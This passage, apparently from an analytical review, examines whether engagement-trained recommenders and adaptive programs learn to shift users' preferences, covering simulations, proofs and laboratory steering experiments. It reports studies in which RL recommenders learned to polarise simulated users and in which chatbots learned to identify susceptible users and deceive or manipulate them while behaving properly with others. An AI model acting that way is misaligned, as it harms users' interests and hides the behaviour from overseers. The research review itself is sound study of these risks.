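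Offering people money to find out what they want may change what they choose. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (2015) analyses a treatment that pays drug users to abstain, and suggests that it works partly by making them deliberate between two concrete options. If so, offering a user money to stay off an app might make them consider the choice more carefully than they ordinarily would. Their response would then help show what they prefer on reflection, but it would be a misleading measure of what drives their use on a normal night.

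For users who refuse the lock, a long break would help show whether their preference for clips comes from the stock K or from a more lasting change. In the example, K halves every month, so four months without clips reduces it from 2 to 0.125, and sleep should be the better choice again. If a user still preferred clips after such a break, with a fresh account and accurate beliefs about what it would show, none of the models in the table would explain the preference well. This would be the best evidence that the user's utility function had changed, provided that people who took the same break but had not received the earlier rewards did not show the same preference.

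## When a learning system would come to exploit its users

The weaknesses described in the last section endanger users only if the software learns to exploit them. When engineers train a recommender on engagement, it learns to repeat whatever raised engagement before, which may include changing the user. Whether it learns to change users depends largely on how far into the future the training score counts engagement.

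### A worked example

Suppose a feed shows one of two kinds of item in each session. Item A always earns 1 click. Item B earns 0.6 clicks the first time and 0.1 more each session after that, because the user's appetite for it grows. After n sessions, A has earned n clicks and B has earned 0.6n + 0.05n(n − 1).

| Sessions | Total clicks from A | Total clicks from B | B's clicks in the latest session |
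|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 31.0 | 2.5 |

The planning horizon is the number of sessions that count towards the score. A system with a horizon of one session always picks A. At nine sessions the two items tie, and beyond nine B scores higher. Showing B loses one click in total over the first four sessions, but the growing appetite makes up for that loss by the ninth.

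Engineers often use a discount factor γ, like the one in the last section, instead of a fixed cut-off, so that a click n sessions from now counts as γⁿ. Over an unlimited future, A is then worth 1/(1 − γ) and B is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) + 0.1γ/(1 − γ)². B is worth more when γ is above 0.8.

Appetites eventually stop growing, and the level at which they stop matters more than how fast they grow. If B levelled off at 1.2 clicks, it would overtake A in the eleventh session. If it levelled off at 1 click or fewer, it would never overtake A, and B would not be worth showing however far ahead the system planned. Slower growth only delays the result. If B gained 0.01 clicks per session instead of 0.1, the tie would come at session 81, which someone who opens an app five times a day reaches in a little over two weeks. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023)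 reports something similar from a simulation of programs that recommend actions to people. In the simulation, the programs could change people's values drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

The example doesn't show whether the user is better off, because the clicks would be the same whether B was conspiracy videos or cookery lessons.

### Bandits and reinforcement learning

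A bandit algorithm estimates the immediate payoff of each option, usually picks the best, and occasionally tries another. A contextual bandit also uses recorded information about the user. Neither accounts for how its current choice will affect the user later.

Full reinforcement learning does. A common version, Q-learning, adds one term to the learning rule from the first section:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

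Here s is the situation in which the system acts, s′ is the situation that follows, and the new term is the value of the best action available in s′. In the example, s could be the number of B items the user has already seen. A user who has seen ten clicks 1.6 times on the next. Once the system has data on such users, their value raises its estimate for users who have seen nine, then eight, and eventually none. To learn this, the system needs a record of past interactions in which some users happened to get long runs of B, but the engineers don't have to tell it anything about appetite.

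A bandit maximises only immediate clicks, so it won't deliberately build up a user's appetite for B, but it can still do so by accident. If it tries B in one session out of ten, and the appetite doesn't fade in between, the sixth try gets 1.1 clicks. A bandit that goes by its most recent results will then switch to B and stay there.

### Hidden incentives

Designers can also give a system a long horizon without meaning to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if acting on it would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not come to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. A one-session recommender has a hidden incentive to show B. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know what could reveal such an incentive, so that the learner would act on it.

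One test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. A program trained only on the current round's reward should defect, and the programs did so with ordinary training.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many copies of the program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward was unchanged and each copy still learned from the current round alone, yet the programs often ended up cooperating, which means giving up reward now for more later. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so the outer loop kept them. Even without an outer loop, a Q-learner with γ set to zero cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. It tended to repeat its moves, so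 it mostly cooperated in rounds when it was already benefiting from having cooperated before.

They also simulated a news service. Showing an article at the top of the page always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. With the outer loop, the recommenders' predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among the more accurate recommenders, those that were right more than 60% of the time. Rotating programs between groups of users, so that none benefits from the changes it makes to its users, worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

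A company also runs an outer loop if it tries several one-session recommenders for three months and keeps the one with the best retention. It is then selecting on three months of results, even though its engineers trained each recommender to optimise a single session. The company would go through far fewer rounds of selection than the simulation did, so the effect might be weak.

### Recommenders that learned to shift preferences

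Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define manipulation without reference to anyone's intentions. They compare the real system with one trained the same way in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect what users later prefer. If the two systems recommend different things in at least one situation, the real one exploits "user tampering". In the worked example, B would stay at 0.6 clicks in the imaginary world, so the system trained there would show A. A real system that shows B is therefore exploiting user tampering.

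They tested this with a Q-learner that made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplified a research finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

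With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and didn't try to polarise the centrist, whose preferences it could not usefully change. The strategy also carried over to users who had not appeared in training.

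However, a crude alternative earned about as many clicks by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept settling on the harmful strategy when a mostly harmless one was available. The similar results also mean that manipulation gained very little here, and a small penalty for polarising users might have prevented it.

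The gain was larger in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The simulation represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130°. Users chose less randomly around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. After each set of items, users moved towards preferences that suited what they expected to see next, while giving some weight to their existing preferences. The simulation compared a myopic recommender, which optimised only the next choice, with one that used reinforcement learning over the whole sequence.

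| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' initial preferences | Value by preferences formed under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender, but the items users chose were worth about nothing by their initial preferences. The penalty in the last row reversed this. It lowered engagement by 30% of what reinforcement learning had achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is very large in an industry where engineers publish gains of around 1%.

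### Users who change because the modeller said so

The main objection to these results is that the simulated users changed because researchers wrote rules that made them change. Krueger and colleagues write that the shifts in their news service happen "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. If real people's preferences don't respond to a feed in this way, a recommender cannot increase its reward by changing them. The simulations are therefore no evidence that real feeds change what people want.

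They do support the claim that if preferences respond to content, and some preferences earn more than others, ordinary training can produce a strategy that exploits this without anyone writing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule by which users became polarised, but the system learned through training to profile users, polarise them and then satisfy them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the conditional claim in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their theorem, a user has one of two sets of preferences, and the system can switch the user from the first to the second but not back. The system is scored at each moment by the user's preferences at that time. If the system could earn a higher long-run average from the changed user than from the unchanged one, every optimal strategy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough. In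 the worked example, this condition is met if B levels off above 1 click, but not if it levels off below. The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be, or whether a real training run would find an optimal strategy.

Another reply is that researchers could learn how preferences change from data instead of inventing the rules. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 records of what simulated users saw and chose, without giving it the users' preferences or the rules by which these changed. It predicted the preferences almost as well as a method that had the true rules. But they had to assume how people choose between items given their preferences, and they tested the model only on simulated users. The model also overestimated the value of the manipulative recommender's results, measured by users' initial preferences, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08,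 although it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, did use records of real people. One dataset has about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers, and the other comes from 1,411 users of Kuaishou. Borrowing from rational addiction theory, they fitted this equation to each video in a session:

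preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C is the logarithm of the time spent on the video, and T is a discounted total of earlier watching in the same session. Preference is the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video the user watched. If w is positive, earlier watching makes further watching more attractive, which Xu and colleagues call addiction. They found a positive w in both datasets. Utility peaked after an average of 6.7 minutes in one and 4.9 minutes in the other, before fatigue set in.

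"Addiction" seems too strong a word for this result. The equation assumes a curve that rises and then falls, and the preference score already includes watch time, so the two sides are bound to be related. The discounting makes each successive video count a tenth as much as the one before, so T reflects one or two videos rather than months of use. The result fits people becoming absorbed for a few minutes and then getting bored, as they might with a magazine.

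Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to imitate these users, with the fitted equation as its reward. The model predicted watch times better than several alternatives. When the researchers reordered the videos to make the categories more varied, the simulated peak came at about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and w became negative. This is a reasonable idea to test on real users, but the same equation both trained the simulator and measured the improvement. The researchers add that platforms could use the simulator to schedule content so that adults keep coming back without burning out.

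In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on approval from users simulated by language models. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive where this earned approval. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. This makes the study most relevant to the personalisation claim, since an average over all users could easily miss harm to 2% of them. Further safety training, or using another model to filter the training conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers chose to make some simulated users susceptible, and only trials with real people can show how many real users are.

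### How long the horizon is in practice

Short horizons can also reward harmful influence, so requiring them is not necessarily safer. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but later makes the user trust the recommendations less. A system that optimises one step at a time chooses clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. The paper mentions that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon makes slow forms of influence possible and gives them time to raise the system's score, but it also makes the score reflect delayed harms if they reduce engagement. If a user sleeps badly but still opens the app every night, the lost sleep does not lower the score.

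Little is publicly known about the horizons of deployed recommenders. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally been myopic and that reinforcement learning was a growing trend, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. Kasirzadeh and Evans also say that Facebook had begun to adopt it, but neither paper gives a horizon in sessions or days. The Kuaishou system from the first section is a clearer case because its training score covers many sessions, so it could in principle learn to build up a user's appetite to get more use in later sessions.

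But its reinforcement learner only weights predictions and does not pick individual clips. It could learn that favouring watch time over comments brings a certain kind of user back sooner. It would have much more trouble learning a plan like showing right-wing articles for a week and left-wing ones afterwards. An outside investigator would therefore need to know what a recommender can control as well as its horizon.

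### Inferring wants from clicks

A system trained on engagement can also harm people whose preferences never change. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this could happen even on a platform run solely for its users' welfare. The platform has to infer what people want from what they do, and they sometimes do things they don't want to do. In the same way, a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps may refill it when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

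In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The deliberate side decides whether to open the app. After each item there is a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive side, in which case the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the deliberate side decides whether to leave. There is also a probability q, after each item, that the deliberate side still has something to gain from the session. An item is worth v on average while that lasts and nothing afterwards, and W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere. If the user opens the app at all, the expected number of items and the expected net value of a session are

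T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the time after that, when the user has had enough but keeps being drawn into one more item. The table gives some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 4/5 | 5 | 5 |
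| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 5/6 | 4/5 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third kinds of content both produce sessions of nine items, but one is worth nine times as much to the user as the other. A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish them. If its engineers keep making the content harder to put down, sessions will lengthen until the net value to the user reaches zero. Beyond that point the user quits, with no earlier decline in use to warn the engineers. In this model, content that is harder to put down can still be good for the user if it is also more enjoyable. Engagement and value then both rise for a while, before value falls as engagement keeps rising.

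The net value never falls below zero because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users correctly predict how their sessions will go and stay away if they expect to lose. This assumption makes the model somewhat optimistic, since a user who underestimated p would keep coming back at a loss.

It also suggests that return visits measure value better than session length does, since the deliberate side decides whether to open the app. That gives some support to Cai and colleagues' view that retention reflects satisfaction, but not when users open the app out of habit or in response to a notification.

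### Whose preferences to serve

Even a platform that could measure preferences perfectly would have to decide which ones to serve if it could also change them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives in 2024 and found a flaw in every one.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
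| Final | Those the user ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial | Those the user started with | Can lock the user into them |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those of each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
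| Myopic | Those of the present moment, one step ahead | Can reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set judged to be correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the user could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to the real-time objective. For the woman in the first section, changing her preferences would lose 0.5 a night until they changed and gain 0.5 a night afterwards, so a system with this objective and a long enough horizon would change them. The final objective counts even the early nights as gains because it scores them by her preferences in June.

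Serving her initial preferences would protect her if she had started using the system in January. If she had started in June, the system would keep offering her clips even after she had changed her mind. Under the last objective in the table, the system would leave her alone, because her January preferences rank the clips below doing nothing. But it would also not offer her a language course that she would dislike in January and be grateful for in June.

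## Laboratory experiments in which software controls the rewards

Laboratory experiments test real people rather than the simulated users in the last section. Several use the simple task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, in which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) challenged other researchers to influence people's choices without making either option better than the other.

### How timing alone can create a preference

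A participant chooses 100 times between two options on a screen, such as a square on the left and a square on the right. After each choice she learns whether it won a reward, usually one cent, but not what the other option would have paid. Before each choice, a program sets whether the left, the right, both or neither will pay. The program is designed to make her choose one option, called the target, as often as possible, but she is not told this.

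The program must assign exactly 25 rewards to the target and 25 to the other option. Otherwise, it could put every reward on the target. Under this rule, a participant who always chose the same option would win 25 cents, whichever option it was, and one who chose by tossing a coin would win 25 cents on average. If participants still tend to favour the target, the timing of the rewards must be the reason.

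An invented version with 12 trials and three rewards on each side shows how this can happen. The target is the left side. The participant starts on the left and stays there after a win. After two misses in a row she tries the right, and if she misses there too, she goes back to the left.

| Trial | Reward on left | Reward on right | Her choice | What she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Left | Win |
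| 2 | No | Yes | Left | Miss |
| 3 | No | No | Left | Miss |
| 4 | No | No | Right | Miss |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Left | Win |
| 6 | No | Yes | Left | Miss |
| 7 | No | No | Left | Miss |
| 8 | No | No | Right | Miss |
| 9 | Yes | No | Left | Win |
| 10 | No | No | Left | Miss |
| 11 | No | No | Left | Miss |
| 12 | No | No | Right | Miss |

All three right-hand rewards fall on trials when she is sure to choose the left, because she has just won there or has just come back from a miss on the right, so she never sees them. She wins three of her nine tries on the left and none of her three on the right. She can reasonably conclude that the left is rewarded more often, although both sides had the same number of rewards. The schedule has given her a false belief, but she still wants to win as often as she can.

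### A program that learned to steer people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program to find such tactics by trial and error. Training it on people would have taken far too many games, so they first built an artificial stand-in for a person. They fitted a recurrent neural network to data published by Dan and Loewenstein, which recorded the choices of 484 people who had played the task under ordinary schedules. This kind of network keeps a running summary of the choices and outcomes so far and uses it to predict the next choice.

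They then froze the stand-in and trained a second program, the adversary, to play against it. On each trial the adversary received the stand-in's current summary, its predicted next choice, the trial number and the number of rewards already assigned to each option. It picked one of four assignments (reward the target, the other option, both or neither) and scored a point if the stand-in chose the target. The adversary learned to maximise its total score over all 100 trials, so it could give up a point now to gain more later, like the long-horizon recommenders in the last section.

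Finally, 157 new people played against the adversary through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The stand-in now tracked each person's choices rather than making its own, and the adversary used the stand-in's updated summary to assign the next rewards. The adversary was no longer being trained, but its reward schedule still adapted to each participant.

People chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The adversary was less effective on people than on the stand-in, which chose the target on 76.4% of trials. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that this may be because the new participants differed from the 484 whose choices were used to train the stand-in.

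In simulated games, the adversary began with a run of rewards on the target, which led the stand-in to keep choosing it. The adversary then used up the other option's rewards by assigning them when the stand-in was unlikely to choose that option. Meanwhile, it saved target rewards for later by rewarding only some target choices, since a stand-in that had settled on the target kept choosing it anyway. When the stand-in switched to the other option, the adversary briefly made target rewards more frequent until the stand-in returned.

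In one simulation, the stand-in tended to alternate between the options, and it usually returned to the target after trying the other option and getting no reward. The adversary learned to place the other option's reward on the trial right after such a try, as on trial 5 of the example.

Dezfouli and colleagues had also trained an adversary against simulated Q-learners, which follow the learning rule from the first section. The adversary got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but with different tactics. For the first half of the task, it gave the target a few rewards and the other option none. Towards the end, it assigned rewards to the other option whenever the learner was more likely than not to choose the target, and added more target rewards to offset any that the learner found on the other option.

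Neither adversary worked well on the opponent the other was trained for. The one trained for people got only 55.2% from Q-learners, and the one trained for Q-learners got 58.1% from the stand-in for people. Because it comes from a stand-in, the second figure only predicts how people would respond. It still suggests that a program needs a fairly accurate model of human learning to steer people well, but a company with records of millions of users could build one without much difficulty.

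Weak transfer shows that the tactics have to suit people rather than Q-learners, but a single fixed schedule might also suit people, so this result does not establish the personalisation claim. No group in the experiment played against the best fixed schedule. The 70% therefore supports the steering claim but does not show how much the adaptation contributed.

### Inducing errors, and winning or sharing money

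In another of the team's experiments, the software controlled the order of the shapes people saw rather than their rewards. In a go/no-go task, participants press the space bar when a "go" shape appears and hold back when a "no-go" shape does. This version had 350 trials, 90% of them "go". Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a new stand-in to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. They then trained an adversary to cause as many mistakes as possible by reordering the shapes, without changing the number of each.

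The 139 people who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order. The analysis excludes anyone who made 32 or more errors. The adversary put more of the no-go shapes late in the task, when people had been more likely to make mistakes. It didn't put them all at the end, because a cluster would probably have made people more alert. The adversary received no information about individual participants. It produced about 23% more errors by exploiting a weakness common enough for one general strategy to work.

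The third experiment was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units, worth one cent each, and could invest any number of them with a trustee. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the trustee decided how much to send back. If the participant invested 10 units, the trustee received 30. Both players ended the round with 20 if the trustee returned 10, but the participant had 10 and the trustee 30 if it returned nothing.

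In this experiment, the trustee was software. Dezfouli and colleagues built the stand-in from the choices of 232 people whose trustee had repaid them at random, then trained two adversaries against it. They trained the first to earn as much as possible and the second to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. They then tested the first on 209 people and the second on 155. The first earned significantly more than either the second or a trustee that repaid at random. The second produced a smaller gap between the players' earnings.

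The profit-seeking adversary made large repayments at first, then cut them sharply. If someone invested only about a fifth of their money in an early round, it might return as much as 75% to encourage a larger investment next time. It returned nothing in the last round because there were no future investments to gain.

The fair adversary also started with generous repayments, but for a different reason. If a participant invests fewer than 5 units, she keeps more than 15, while the trustee receives less than 15 even after her investment is tripled. No repayment can then make the round equal. The software therefore had to win her trust before it could share the money fairly, and later its repayments became roughly proportional to what she invested. Both adversaries steered people by controlling rewards, but only one did so at their expense, so evidence that software can steer people is not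 enough to establish that it can exploit them.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein had published their task to announce a competition. They wanted to know whether people who rely on psychological principles ("choice architects") or people who use mathematical models of learning ("choice engineers") would be better at influencing choices. Teams could enter a static schedule, with every reward fixed in advance, or a dynamic one, in which a program assigns the next rewards based on the participant's earlier choices. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules.

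In the researchers' simulations, Q-learners chose the target 55% of the time when all its rewards came at the start and all the other option's came at the end. A static schedule optimised for Q-learners raised this to 64%, and a dynamic one to 70%. When the schedules were optimised for a different model of learning, the results fell to 53% and 52%, below the 55% from the simple schedule.

The competition tested the entries on 3,521 people, again through Mechanical Turk. Each person played against one schedule. The organisers assigned more participants to the schedules that were doing well, to identify the best ones efficiently.

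A schedule built with a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) won the static contest. The model combines several tendencies in how people choose, such as repeating the last choice and sometimes trying something else. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the CATIE schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. Ori Plonsky, who designed CATIE with Ido Erev, is also an author of the paper on the results, but the ranking depended on the participants' choices, not on his judgement.

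Two slightly different versions of a dynamic algorithm, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), did better still. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the algorithm. The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time.

RaCaS uses no mathematical model of learning. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, the idea came from informal tests of their static schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they thought they had worked out the logic. The team guessed that people might be drawn to a pattern they could understand, even if it brought no greater reward.

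The algorithm therefore rewards choices of the target at regular intervals. It first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, every fourth and, in the middle of the session, every fifth. The intervals shorten again towards the end. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops until she commits to the target again. If she gets no reward for ten choices in a row, the algorithm switches to an easier pattern. RaCaS assigns the other option's rewards to trials when the target also carries a reward, because a participant following the pattern is then especially likely to choose the target. It assigns any left over to the final trials.

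This is almost the opposite of a slot machine's unpredictable schedule. The results are compatible, because experiments on unpredictable rewards mostly measure how long people continue after the rewards stop, while the competition measured what people chose while rewards were still available. But software can also influence people without being unpredictable.

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that RaCaS, a qualitative idea, beat every other entry. Both conclusions are defensible because the organisers ran the static and dynamic contests separately. Both approaches produced strong preferences between options with equal rewards, so the disagreement matters little to the claim that software can steer people's choices.

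Shani-Narkiss and colleagues put the effect of RaCaS at 1.16 standard deviations. For comparison, they cite a meta-analysis in which the average nudge had an effect of only 0.04 after correction for publication bias. The comparison is generous to RaCaS, because people have little reason to resist being steered between two identical squares. The figures also imply that the effect varied between participants with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so some people hardly favoured the target.

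### What the participants lost

RaCaS also provides some evidence on exploitation, because the participants had a clear goal of their own, to win as many rewards as possible. They won about 25 on average, no more than they would have by tossing a coin for each choice. Among people who played against the other schedules, those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 30.6 on average, and the rest won 28.6. RaCaS therefore cost its participants roughly three to five cents each.

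Most schedules allow an attentive participant to do better than chance. If rewards on the left stop and rewards on the right begin, she can notice and switch. RaCaS discouraged participants from checking the other side, and those who checked it had little reason to return. Participants who chose each option between 40% and 60% of the time won an average of 28 rewards, while the rest won 24.6. Participants whom RaCaS steered strongly often missed the rewards it had left on the other side for the final trials.

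This is exploitation in the sense used in the exploitation claim, though the harm was tiny. The most likely cause is a mistaken belief that the target gave more reward per choice. Participants tried the other option less and less, and often found nothing when they did, so their own experience supported this belief.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think people may also value regularity for its own sake. They acknowledge that their results could instead reflect a feeling of control, a dislike of uncertainty or the direct reinforcing effect of a correct prediction. If participants do value regularity, they may have given up a few cents in return for something they liked, which would weaken the case for exploitation. But RaCaS would then be using an existing preference rather than creating one, so this explanation would not support the changed-utility claim either.

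### Static against adaptive schedules

The 12-trial example shows why a test of the personalisation claim depends so much on the static schedule chosen for comparison. Suppose a second participant follows the same rules as the first, except that he tries the right after a single miss. On the same schedule, he happens to choose the right on trials 5 and 6 and wins both times. He chooses the left on only six of the 12 trials.

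An adaptive program could avoid this. It would place each right-hand reward only when the participant had just won on the left or had just come back from the right. The impatient participant would then choose the left eight times, and the patient one would still choose it nine times.

| Schedule | Patient participant's choices of left | Impatient participant's choices of left |
|---|---|---|
| The original static schedule | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
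| The adaptive program | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| A better static schedule | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The schedule in the last row gives the same result without any adaptation. It puts a reward on both sides in each of the first three trials. Both participants start on the left, win and stay there for all three trials, so they never find out what was on the right. This schedule would fail with someone who started on the right, but it shows that comparing an adaptive program with a mediocre static schedule can make personalisation look useful when it isn't.

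The competition is a much better comparison, because rival teams were trying to find the best static schedule. One version of RaCaS beat the winning static schedule by 3 to 8 percentage points and the other by 2 to 7 (95% confidence intervals), which implies that the static winner scored about 65%. The RaCaS team's own best static schedule scored roughly 64%, not significantly less than the winner.

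| Schedule | Does it adapt to the individual? | Who played | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and Loewenstein's best for Q-learners | No | Simulated Q-learners | 64% |
| Dan and Loewenstein's best for Q-learners | Yes | Simulated Q-learners | 70% |
| RaCaS team's best static schedule | No | People | About 64% |
| Winner of the static contest | No | People | About 65% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | Yes | People | 70% |
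| RaCaS | Yes | People | 69.8% |

Static schedules scored 64 or 65%, while two very different adaptive programs reached about 70%. This suggests that personalisation helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Unlike the static winner, RaCaS both adapts to the participant and uses a regular pattern, and either difference could explain its advantage. A static schedule can also reward the target on every third trial, so part of the effect of regularity may not require adaptation. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't compare their adversary with a static schedule in the same experiment, so its 70% comes from a different group of people than the static scores.

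It is also uncertain whether anyone found the best static schedule, because there are so many. Dan and Loewenstein point out that a dynamic program can always copy a static schedule, so with an accurate model of the participant, the best dynamic program cannot do worse than the best static one. This doesn't show how much better, if at all, the dynamic program would do. In practice, adapting to the individual didn't guarantee success, since RaCaS also beat the other dynamic entries.

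A simple way to separate the two explanations would be to record the schedule that RaCaS produces for one participant and replay it to another. The second participant would get the same number of rewards in the same order, but they would not depend on what she did. If she were steered less than the first participant, the difference would be due to adaptation. With enough pairs of participants, this would measure the effect of adaptation directly, although the replayed schedule should still be compared with the best static one.

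Even if adaptation explains the whole gap, it accounts for about 5 of the 20 points by which RaCaS exceeded indifference. A schedule that ignored the individual achieved the other 15, so most of the steering in this task did not require personalisation. This proportion may not hold for a video feed, because every reward in the experiments was a cent and a program could adapt only the timing. A recommender can also choose the reward, and people differ much more in which videos they enjoy than in whether they would like a cent.

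### Looking for signs of steering in behaviour

In the more recent *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues examined whether an auditor could detect this kind of steering from people's choices alone. They fitted neural networks with only four hidden units to behaviour in a two-option task and a go/no-go task. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) had used similarly small networks in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* to study how people and animals learn. Networks this small are easier to interpret than the larger ones that Dezfouli and colleagues trained.

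The analysis looks for fixed points, the states in which a network would settle if the same event, such as choosing the left option and winning nothing, kept happening. For repeated misses on one option, George and colleagues report that the fixed point moved from −0.24 under normal conditions to +1.11 under an adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing that option again, as their units suggest, the probability rises from about 44% to 75%. Someone who would normally drift away from an option that kept failing would instead keep choosing it.

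This would fit the adversary's tactic of rewarding the target only some of the time. Once people are used to occasional misses, another miss gives them little reason to leave. However, two abstracts of the work on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, give different interpretations of the result. One claims that adversaries reshape "the entire attractor landscape" of human decisions. In the other, George and colleagues report that in the two-option task the fixed points moved significantly for misses but not for rewards (p = 0.396). The second, narrower claim matches the reported numbers better.

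Neither abstract includes the source of the data or the kind of review the work has had, so the results are best treated as preliminary. The tasks match those of Dezfouli and colleagues, whose data are public. If the results use those data, different people took part in the normal and adversarial conditions. A change in a fixed point would then be a difference between groups, and might arise partly because the networks were fitted to different sequences of rewards.

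The claim that a person's susceptibility is predictable before any manipulation begins would also be hard to explain. George and colleagues report a correlation of −0.60 between people's baseline fixed points and their susceptibility, and describe 36% of people as resistant. To establish that susceptibility is predictable, they would need to measure the same people before and during the manipulation. Even then, if they defined susceptibility as the change from baseline, some negative correlation would appear by chance, because people whose baseline was measured too high would tend to score lower the next time.

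The proposed audit would fit a small network to each user's behaviour, calculate the fixed point for repeated misses, and flag users whose fixed point had moved outside the natural range. An app has no obvious equivalent of a miss, since a clip can be mildly interesting. The natural range would also be hard to establish if software had already tuned every user's feed, and users' behaviour could change for reasons unrelated to the app.

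An auditor with access to the company's records might do better to examine the rewards directly. In the laboratory task, a program steering a participant toward one option tends to place rewards on the other when the participant is least likely to choose it. An auditor who could see which rewards were available on each trial, including those the participant missed, could test for that pattern without inferring anything about the participant's mind. On a feed, the auditor could similarly check when the system shows good clips and when it withholds them.

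### Minutes of play and cents at stake

The laboratory experiments are very short compared with how long people use an app. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 100 choices, which took participants 4.6 minutes on average. In that time a program can teach someone that the left option seems more rewarding than the right, but the slower changes described earlier, such as a habit that persists after its outcome loses its appeal, would probably need far more repetition. Experiments on real products have lasted much longer, but with less control over the rewards.

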